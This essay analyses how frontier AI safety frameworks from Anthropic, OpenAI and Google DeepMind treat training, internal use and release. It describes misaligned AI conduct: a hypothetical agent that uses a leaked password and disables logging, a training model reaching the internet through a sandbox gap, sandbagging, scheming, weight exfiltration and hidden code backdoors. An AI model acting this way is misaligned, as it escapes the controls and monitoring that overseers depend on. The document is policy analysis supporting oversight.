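# How frontier AI safety frameworks treat training, internal use and external release

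## Training, internal use and release as three separate decisions

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer links dangerous capabilities of its models to the safeguards it will apply. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. METR, an organisation that tests such models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and a first company piloted it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each had a framework by May 2024. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with one.

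A developer has to decide whether to train a model or continue training it, whether to let its own staff and software agents use it, and whether to let anyone outside use it, and the answers can differ. Late in 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to strengthen its safeguards first, although no incident had prompted the delay, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That decision concerned only training. In November, OpenAI released a model that finds and exploits security flaws, but only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. A developer may also set a strict condition for release and none for internal use, which matters most for harm that a model could do without outside help.

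### The three stages

Training is the stage in which a developer builds and tests a model, before anyone uses it for practical work. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a scorer grades each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it operates) to make highly graded behaviour more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks whether code runs, or people who rate answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that such ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. A model can then learn to earn high grades in ways its developer did not want. A model may also already be acting during reinforcement learning, for instance by running code and using tools.

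Internal use, which developers call internal deployment, is practical work with the model inside the company, by staff or automated agents. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use the most advanced future systems internally before giving anyone else access. External release, or external deployment, makes the model available to people or organisations outside the company. Access can range from a handful of approved customers to anyone who uses a public app.

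OpenAI, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), divides a model's life in the same way and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During training, OpenAI knows least about the model's alignment (how far its goals match those its developer intended), so it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. As the model gets wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment itself and on controls in the surrounding system.

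### Where the borders blur

Developers save copies of an unfinished model, known as checkpoints, and testers may connect some of them to a command line or a browser to find out what they can do. With these tools, a model still in training can take some of the same actions as a model in use. OpenAI counts training, testing and use inside a sandbox as research, so its scheme separates research from internal use roughly at the edge of the sandbox. That separation depends on the sandbox containing the model. In September 2026 a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a gap in the network settings, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

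Agents that do research unattended are a harder case. Suppose an engineer asks a model on Friday evening to improve the code that will train its successor, and reads the results on Monday. This is internal use because the model is doing practical work, but it is also part of the successor's training. A fault that the agent leaves in the code, by accident or otherwise, can pass into the successor. A check on the successor would not necessarily cover the agent that wrote the code. The agent might also start forty small training runs over the weekend, none of which a person decided to start.

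Training continues after release. OpenAI noted in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This raises the question of whether an improved version is a new model that needs new decisions. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Google counts checkpoints and versions as the same model when their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run.

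### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person does with a model, such as a cyberattack that a criminal carries out with its help. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or takes actions that its developer did not intend and would not approve of. Bengio and colleagues contrast misuse with malfunction, which is broader than misalignment because it also covers a model that gets a fact wrong without pursuing anything. A misalignment safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm from the model's own unintended actions.

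An outsider can misuse a model only after the developer releases it or somebody steals the weights. Before release, the main defences against misuse are therefore securing the weights and controlling which employees have access. Google DeepMind planned its first framework largely along these lines. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that safeguards would focus primarily on security, to prevent theft of models, and on deployment, to prevent misuse.

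A model with an unintended goal can do harm without any outsider's involvement, wherever it can act and has something worth damaging within reach. Both conditions can be met long before release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the danger of misuse depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Loss of control, he says, depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well the developer can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

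Internal use may well be the riskiest of the three stages for harm from misalignment. A model used inside the company that built it can be close to the weights, the monitoring software and the code for later models. Anthropic, in its *Risk Report* (2026), judges catastrophic harm less likely from external use than from internal use, at least where the cause is misalignment that Anthropic knows of or that appears only in certain contexts. But Anthropic is assessing its own models, and release adds risks. It multiplies the number of copies running, and customers may give agents wide access to their own machines, where the developer sees less. A check for misalignment before release is therefore still useful, but it comes too late to cover the months when only the developer had the model.

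During training, a model should have less access to outside systems than at any later stage, because it runs in a sandbox. This is also when the developer knows least about the model, because the tests that might reveal an unintended goal have not yet been run or have covered only earlier checkpoints.

### A model that is safer outside than inside

Suppose a hypothetical coding model tries to get around permissions that block its task. The company releases it as a chat window with no tools and a filter for dangerous topics. A customer pastes in some code, reads the model's suggestion and decides whether to use it. In this setting, the model has almost no opportunity to get around permissions, and at worst it proposes a shortcut that the customer ought to reject.

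Inside the company, an engineer runs the same hypothetical model as an agent. OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家, citing OpenAI's own account. With similar access, the hypothetical model encounters a locked folder, finds a colleague's password in an old Slack thread and uses it. It then turns off a logging program that was slowing the job down. The filter for dangerous topics isn't triggered, because nobody asked for anything dangerous.

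The company could reasonably approve the chat window and refuse the agent, or allow the agent only with narrower permissions and a monitor that can stop an action before it takes effect. If its framework has a condition for release only, the company examines the chat window but not the agent. A model with expert knowledge of pathogens and no such habit would be riskier to release than to use internally, because screened staff could work with it at little risk, while an open release would give anyone access to that knowledge.

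### From evaluation to decision

To write a framework, a developer starts with a way severe harm could occur and identifies the minimum capability a model would need to make it possible. That minimum becomes a capability threshold, which Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level. The developer then runs evaluations to test whether a model has reached the threshold. METR found that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. According to Rijo, Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level because a model might cross the critical level between evaluations.

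A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can fail a task it is able to do. Anthropic (2026) concedes that some tests in the first year of its safety policy lacked basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was still developing evaluations for this risk.

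When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place, and a gate determines when they are required. A gate is a condition that must hold before a model may enter a stage or remain in it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before a model with "High" capability is deployed. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A gate also needs a consequence for failing to meet the condition. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

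Safeguards rarely remove a risk altogether, so the company has to judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Suppose an agent would attempt 100 forbidden actions in a year and a monitor stops 90 of them, letting ten through. A second monitor that also stops 90 per cent would reduce the ten to one if the two monitors fail on unrelated cases, but it would stop none of the ten if both miss the same well-disguised actions. Developers layer safeguards to reduce residual risk, an approach known as defence in depth, but the reduction depends heavily on how independent the layers are. The residual risk can be large in practice. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten tries could still get hidden or hostile instructions past a model's safeguards about half the time.

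At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, company leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who decide therefore belong to the organisation that wants to use or sell the model. Mathur reports that Amodei has since proposed that regulators be given the power to block training, internal deployment and commercial release.

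Capability thresholds suit misuse better than misalignment. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities establish what a model can do, which is most of what a developer needs to know about misuse, since it can safely assume that somebody will want to do harm. Misalignment risk also depends on whether the model has unintended goals, and a very capable model may have none. Developers that rely on capability thresholds for misalignment reason that a model too weak to evade supervision or do serious research can do only limited damage, whatever its goals. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model above the threshold, so the developer needs another kind of evidence.

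A safety case is one way to organise that evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. The writer states a main claim, splits it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each, so that a reviewer can see which part fails if a piece of evidence is wrong. Because each safety case covers a given context, a sound one for the invented coding model in its chat window would provide very little evidence about the safety of the same model with an engineer's passwords.

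In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI extends the idea to training, arguing that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

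### Versions of the three frameworks

Anthropic dates its versions by the day they take effect, while the dates for Google DeepMind and OpenAI are publication dates. The latest Anthropic text listed here is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). According to Rijo, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 was still its newest on 23 September 2026. OpenAI (2025) gives only the month for OpenAI's original framework.

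OpenAI is writing a successor to its version 2. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) covered the announcement in August, and at the end of September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document and is not in the table.

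| Date | Developer | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | 1.0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | First version |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 1.0 |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | 2.0 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | 2.0 |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | 2.1 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | 2 |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | 2.2 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 3.0 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | 3.0 |
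| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.1 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | 3.1 |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic | 3.2 |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | 3.4 |

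## The first frameworks, 2023 to 2024

In the first versions of the three frameworks, each company set conditions for stopping training, and Anthropic also set rules for staff use. But most of the safeguards behind those conditions were meant to stop people from stealing or misusing the model. The original wording therefore only partly supports critics' common reading of the frameworks as rules about misuse and public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes many such policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as focused on testing models before public release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the same year, reduces OpenAI's first text to a promise to prevent misuse in external deployment.

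### Anthropic's version 1.0

Anthropic organised its first policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a set of capabilities with the measures they require. A chess program belongs at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. It also defined ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

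A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. To test for the second, Anthropic drew up five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that spreads a language-model agent to poorly secured machines. Another was to set up a counterfeit of Anthropic's own service and use it to steal access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Misalignment was among the dangers Anthropic considered from the start. It tested for self-copying and survival because systems with these abilities could behave contrary to their designers' intent and cause a catastrophe "even if no one deliberately intends to misuse them".

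Anthropic then divided the risks into deployment risks and containment risks. Deployment risks come from active use of a model, whether by customers or by the company's own staff. Containment risks come from merely possessing the model, since a thief might steal it or it might escape during internal use. Deployment measures determine when Anthropic may use a model, and containment measures determine when it may start or continue training one. METR's essay gives a good reason for tying containment to training. A company can end the risks of a public service by switching it off, but once the company has trained a model, somebody could steal the weights even if all further training stops.

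Anthropic promised to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, including during training, to see whether they were nearing the next level. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that a result would have required without improvements in training methods. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute of the dangerous level. If a model narrowly avoided triggering them, the next round should catch it in time, because its effective compute would have grown only fourfold. This margin depends on whether Anthropic correctly judged where the danger begins.

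When tests suggested that a model was close to the next level, Anthropic would activate that level's containment measures and continue training if the measures were ready. If they were not, it would pause training and investigate whether the tests had been too cautious. If they had been, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, would consider deleting them.

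This procedure implemented the training half of Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's call for such policies, described the promise as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The company allowed itself to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

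If Anthropic paused an ASL-3 training run, the measures it needed to complete before resuming mainly concerned security. It had to make theft of the weights unlikely for criminals and expensive for states, restrict knowledge of its training methods to those who needed it, and define ASL-4 along with tests for it. None of this involved finding out what the model's goals were. Anthropic concentrated on human thieves because, it explained, an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to get past even simple security measures to steal its own weights. A model with an unintended goal could therefore continue training as long as its weights were secure.

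#### Staff use and release

"Deployment" in Anthropic's policy included use by staff. The summary table places the deployment measures under "Required for internal/external use", and Anthropic applied the ASL-3 measures to "producing ASL-3 model outputs (externally or internally)". But it did not use the word consistently. When it promised to halt further deployment if a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, it meant deployment to new customers.

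For staff use of an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would run automated misuse detection, keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and monitor the logs for harmful use and for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Monitoring for such attempts is a safeguard against misalignment, because it concerns actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic counted reinforcement learning as internal use for this purpose, so the logging also covered training. It promised to respond promptly to alarms but did not specify when an alarm would lead it to end a training run or withdraw the model from staff.

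Before release, an ASL-3 model had to pass an adversarial test known as red-teaming. It passed if world-class experts, working with prompting specialists, tried and failed to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic. Each form of access had to pass, and Anthropic doubted that published weights or unmoderated fine-tuning ever could. The test covered only misuse. Read literally, the requirement also applied to staff use, although testers could hardly run the test without first using the model inside the company.

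Anthropic left its strongest misalignment demands for ASL-4 and called its description of them an early guess. It imagined automated monitoring of all use for attempts to steal weights or alter training runs, with alarms that would trigger a shutdown. It also mentioned an "affirmative case" that its models would not strategically undermine safety measures, which later versions developed. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, also placed the danger of AI systems escaping human control at ASL-4.

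### OpenAI's beta framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rates each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each category has a score before mitigation and a score after it. The first reflects the worst that testers can get the model to do, including with versions they have fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. The second comes from running the same tests with the safeguards in place.

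OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower in every category after mitigation. It would develop the model further if some scores remained high, but not if any remained critical.

| Score before mitigation | Score after mitigation | May OpenAI release it? | May OpenAI develop it further? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | High | No | Yes |
| Critical | High | No | Yes, with evidence of alignment |
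| Critical | Critical | No | Only to improve safety |

A model that stayed at high thus could not be released but could remain in development. It is less clear whether staff could use it for ordinary work, because the framework had no rule barring internal use as such at any particular score. OpenAI defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact" and development as activities that enhance the technology. Using a finished model to write payroll software is neither. Using an agent to improve OpenAI's training code is arguably development, in which case only a critical score would rule it out.

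Inside the company, OpenAI did have to strengthen its security against theft once a model reached high risk before mitigation, or once OpenAI forecast that it would. This might mean limiting access to a named group of people, introducing a strict approval process, or running the model only in restricted environments. OpenAI justified these limits as a way to stop outsiders from bypassing its safeguards by stealing the model, though they would also reduce the number of places where a misaligned model could act.

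#### Training at OpenAI

OpenAI explicitly extended these processes to training runs and said it would test checkpoints. It planned evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Its twofold compute interval was shorter than Anthropic's fourfold one, but OpenAI did not quantify a safety margin and relied on forecasts for lead time.

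A worked example in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a forecast could stop a training run. OpenAI discovers a better prompting technique and now expects a model to reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. The Preparedness team, which runs the evaluations, asks for an urgent review. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast, and OpenAI halts training and development of the model until safeguards can keep the risk at high or below. It also strengthens security, since thieves would now want the model. In this example, the duty to act begins before the dangerous capability exists and doesn't depend on a planned release.

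The safeguards still had to work, and OpenAI would judge this by rerunning its capability tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises this method because safeguards tend to hold when a tester simply asks for something dangerous, but a determined user can find a way around them. The method is also poorly suited to misalignment. A model with an unintended goal might refuse every dangerous request in a test and so get a lower score, but OpenAI would learn little from those refusals about what the model would do unasked.

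#### The sentence on alignment

OpenAI addressed this problem in one sentence at the end of its rules on restricting development. It wrote that to guard against critical risk before mitigation, it needed "dependable evidence that the model is sufficiently aligned that it does not initiate" tasks at that level of risk "unless explicitly instructed to do so". The exception for instructions separates misalignment from misuse. A model would fail this requirement if it launched a devastating cyberattack on its own initiative, but not if an operator ordered the attack, and the company would need other safeguards to stop the operator.

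By placing the sentence there, OpenAI made evidence of alignment a condition for developing the most dangerous models, so the evidence would be needed long before any release. The standard was also demanding if read literally. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* accepts that a model that met it would be more or less safe, but objects that OpenAI never explained how to tell whether a model met it or how much assurance would be enough. The objection is strong, because a reviewer could not have told from the text whether a month of good behaviour in a sandbox counted as dependable evidence or whether OpenAI would have to understand the model's internal workings.

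A model reaches the critical level for autonomy in OpenAI's framework if it can survive and replicate with minimal human instruction, copy itself out past current security, or do AI research fully autonomously. In some of the framework's illustrative tests, a model tries to break through the defences around its own weights or to persuade employees to copy the weights elsewhere. In another, OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to hide backdoors in the code it writes and checks whether any employees run the code. These tests would measure whether a model could subvert the company from inside if told to, but an alignment test would be needed to establish whether it would try without being told.

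OpenAI's leadership could decide without the Safety Advisory Group whether a training run should stop, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI regarded pausing deployment or development as a last resort, but one that might be necessary. In February 2025 it restated the medium and high rules as current, so they stayed in place for more than a year.

### Google DeepMind's version 1.0

Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024 as an exploratory document and aimed to implement it by early 2025. The framework's critical capability levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research and development. Google DeepMind aimed to test models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It wanted its early warning tests to flag a model before the model came within a factor of six of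 a critical level. Because the testing interval and the margin are the same size, a model that narrowly avoided being flagged could be almost at the critical level by the next round of tests. Anthropic's plan left more room for delay or error.

If a model triggered the early warning tests before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early warning tests. The purpose was to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security mitigations, or was deployed at that level without appropriate deployment mitigations. The framework therefore covered training too, but the condition for continuing it was protection against theft. More precise testing could also be a reasonable alternative to a hold, since there is less reason to stop if a better test shows that a model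 is further from danger than the first one suggested.

Security mitigations protect the model's weights. They range from level 0, which is ordinary industry practice, to level 4, at which people generally cannot access the weights at all. At level 2, for instance, the company stops individuals outside the core research team from obtaining raw weights on their own, with exceptions for business need. These measures apply even to unreleased models, and the higher levels might also make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere.

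Deployment mitigations limit what people can do with the model and run from level 0 to level 3. Level 1 includes measures such as safety fine-tuning and filters aimed at the dangerous capability. At level 2, the company uses a safety case to set a target for how well the safeguards must hold, and deploys the model only after a red team has shown that they meet it. Level 2 also includes some protection against inappropriate access inside the company, such as automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments. Level 3 calls for "highly restricted and monitored internal use" and high confidence that nobody can access the capability. Google DeepMind acknowledged that how to achieve this was still an open research problem.

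Google DeepMind had thus considered staff use, but mainly the risk of the wrong employee gaining access to a dangerous capability. It also did not specify which deployment level each critical capability required. A reader could not tell whether a model able to automate AI research would need level 1, 2 or 3, and so whether the company had to monitor its internal use at all. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* criticised this gap and argued that the framework contained no commitments, noting that it often used the word "aim" and never "commit".

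#### Autonomy and machine-learning research

Google DeepMind's first autonomy level describes a model that can acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Anthropic tested for a similar ability at ASL-3. Anthropic was partly concerned that such a model might act against its designers' wishes, whereas Google DeepMind defined the whole domain as risks from the misuse of autonomous models. It explained that bad actors could use such a model for many kinds of harm and that the activity would be hard to contain.

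Google DeepMind's framework set two levels for machine-learning research. A model at the first level could significantly accelerate AI research at a leading laboratory if used widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. A model at the second could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. A developer would want to use both kinds of model internally, and a misaligned one could sabotage its successors. Google DeepMind mentioned the danger of attaining other powerful models unsafely, but it justified both levels by the risk of misuse, because mismanaging such a model might spread advanced AI to malicious actors who could then do harm with it.

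Google DeepMind's framework lists misalignment under future work. The company wrote that protection against "the risk of systems acting adversarially against humans" might require new evaluations and control measures. Dragan and colleagues explained that the framework would complement the company's alignment research, so the omission does not show that Google DeepMind was ignoring the problem. However, no result from that research could allow or block a step under the framework.

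### How far the common reading holds

All three texts covered development as well as release, although they are commonly read as covering only release. METR's comparison of such policies listed conditions for halting development and deployment as a shared element. Anthropic later described its first policy as a commitment not to "train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the conditions for training could be much less strict than those for release. Anthropic could continue training an ASL-3 model that had failed the red-team test if its containment measures were in place, and OpenAI could develop a model whose risk was one level too high for deployment.

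The reading is much more convincing as a claim about misuse than about misalignment. METR's essay lists three things a misaligned agent might attempt inside a company: sabotaging AI research, copying its weights out, and persuading or coercing people to support it. Strong security helps with the second, because measures that keep thieves from taking the weights may also keep the model from sending them elsewhere. It does little to stop an agent from hiding a fault in code it has permission to edit. Anthropic's log monitoring might catch such an agent, if the people or programs reading the logs recognised the fault.

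Internal use was the least developed of the three stages. Only Anthropic set specific measures for it, and those began at ASL-3, a level it believed no model had yet reached. In 2025, Stix and colleagues recommended that frameworks explicitly cover internal deployment and require tests for scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals) before staff could use a system.

The companies had also postponed the question of alignment. OpenAI would require dependable evidence of alignment only at the critical risk level, Anthropic would require an affirmative case only at a level it had not yet defined, and Google DeepMind had left the subject to future versions of its framework. This was defensible if dangerous autonomy was some way off and tests would give warning of it. However, Anthropic noted that a misaligned ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its capabilities from some tests. In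 February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework to cover deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while pursuing others. OpenAI added misalignment during internal deployment to its own framework that April.

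## Anthropic from October 2024 to early 2026: the affirmative case

Anthropic's second policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, tied the question of alignment to a model's ability to do AI research, which Anthropic could test. If a model could automate enough of that research, Anthropic expected to have to argue in writing that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable. It called this argument an affirmative case. Version 2.1 made the case a definite requirement in March 2025, and version 2.2 kept the requirement that May. Anthropic also used the phrase for more routine arguments, such as one showing that a model was still far below a threshold, but those did not address the model's goals.

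### Thresholds and testing

In version 1.0, "ASL-3" could describe either a model or its safeguards. From version 2.0 it described only safeguards, which Anthropic divided into a security standard and a deployment standard. Each capability threshold had its own required safeguards, so a model might need only one of the two ASL-3 standards. A model needed both if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a threshold that version 2.1 named CBRN-3.

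Anthropic no longer treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive as a reason to move it to ASL-3, having concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not require such strong measures. It replaced this trigger with a checkpoint, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then begin testing for the AI research thresholds and aim to have ASL-3 security nearly ready.

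Testing became less frequent and less rigid. Anthropic kept its fourfold compute trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months. It dropped the fixed sixfold safety margin, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Evaluators would instead forecast informally how much a model might improve before the next round of testing. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it, so doubt about a model's abilities favoured stronger safeguards.

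### Security, staff use and release

The security standard protected the weights throughout a model's life, including during training. At ASL-2 it had to stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3 it had to protect the weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, state hackers using untargeted methods, and most employees. States that specifically targeted Anthropic were out of scope, as were about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of its workforce to work on meeting the standard.

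Version 2.2 narrowed the protection against employees by excluding anyone who already had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Version 2.0 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic defended the change partly by explaining that the main danger from a model able to automate research was "autonomous internal sabotage" rather than theft. That is a reasonable argument for spending less on preventing theft, but it also means that the ASL-3 Security Standard, which Anthropic required for such a model, was aimed mostly at the lesser danger. Some of the standard's controls, such as limits on access and checks on the software used to build models, would also hinder a misaligned agent, although Anthropic's list of attackers contained only people and organisations.

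Deployment still included use by employees. Before general release under the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, red-teamers had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to be able to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic also had to find and fix jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) quickly. Staff and other trusted users could have a version with weaker safeguards if vetting, access controls, monitoring and logs gave equivalent assurance. This was more practical for staff use than the red-team test in version 1.0.

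The deployment standard, however, dealt only with misuse. When Anthropic replaced its detailed measures with broader goals in version 2.0, the ASL-3 standard no longer required monitoring staff use for unexpected actions by the model itself. Anthropic mentioned the risk that an AI system might try to subvert its operators' goals only as an example of future risks that might lead the company to refine the framework.

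### Training when safeguards were missing

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures. These had to give the same assurance as the ASL-3 safeguards but could be faster or simpler to set up. Anthropic might block certain responses from a deployed model, switch to a weaker model for some subjects, or keep stored weights on an isolated network built only for that purpose. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely.

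A separate rule applied if Anthropic had a successor in pre-training but had not yet put in place the ASL-3 security that a finished model needed. Anthropic would compare the two models as training went on. Once the successor matched the finished model in effective compute, Anthropic would pause the successor's training until it had implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard and established that the standard was sufficient. According to a footnote, meeting the security standard was enough to continue training, even if Anthropic had not met the deployment standard.

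It is unclear whether interim measures could also end such a pause. An isolated network might protect the successor's weights as well as the full standard would, but the rule for pre-training mentions only the standard. Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures, and this posed a serious risk to the world. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

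### The AI research thresholds

Version 2.0 had a single threshold for AI research, which a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically accelerating the growth of effective compute. At that threshold, Anthropic required a "strong" affirmative case about misaligned goals and at least ASL-3 security, though it expected to require more. It postponed the details until a model reached the software checkpoint.

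In version 2.1, Anthropic split its AI R&D threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the ability to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. AI R&D-5 covered the ability to dramatically accelerate AI R&D. For this second threshold, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states, and expected to require an affirmative case as well.

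Anthropic quantified dramatic acceleration. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power used to train frontier models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold and that improvements made after training contributed a further threefold, though this last figure was an informal estimate. Multiplied together, the three give growth of about 35-fold a year. A model would reach AI R&D-5 if Anthropic observed or projected two years of such growth within one year, which is 35 times 35, or a little over 1,200-fold. Anthropic rounded this to about 1,000.

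The two thresholds require different kinds of evidence. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic could compare a model with a junior colleague. For AI R&D-5, it had to estimate how fast the world's most capable model was improving, which also depends on other companies, and then judge how much of that improvement was due to AI.

### The affirmative case and the decisions it governed

An affirmative case for AI R&D-4 had to identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals, and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to acceptable levels. It would include, where relevant:

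- evidence about the model's capabilities;
- evidence about its alignment;
- mitigations, such as monitoring;
- the overall reasoning that connected them.

Anthropic did not define an acceptable level. Under its general procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the required safeguards were adequate. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, before going ahead. Anthropic could consult outside experts before a decision but did not have to.

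It is harder to establish which decisions required the affirmative case. Anthropic listed the case among the required safeguards, and the policy allowed both training and deployment of models above a threshold once those safeguards were in place. On that reading, Anthropic would have needed a finished case before it could train a model further, let staff use it or release it. But the footnote on training allowed Anthropic to continue with the security standard alone. The footnote may have meant only that the deployment standard could wait, or that training never depended on the affirmative case. The second reading fits better with the purpose of the pause, which was to prevent theft.

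The definition of deployment supports requiring an affirmative case for staff use, but Anthropic set no deadline and did not say that the case had to be complete before the first employee used the model. It wanted to finish capability testing within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, and did not rule out staff use in the meantime. The interim rules covered only the ASL-3 standards, so Anthropic did not explain what would count as an interim measure if the case was late.

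| Decision under version 2.2 | Model at CBRN-3 | Model at AI R&D-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | ASL-3 security | ASL-3 security; need for an affirmative case unclear |
| Use by staff | ASL-3 security and deployment standards, with alternative controls for trusted users | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case, with no stated deadline |
| General release | ASL-3 security and deployment standards, including red-teaming | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case |

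The affirmative case therefore applied most clearly to release decisions. Even for release, a model that had reached only AI R&D-4 was not required to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, so nearly all the protection against misalignment would have to come from the affirmative case.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

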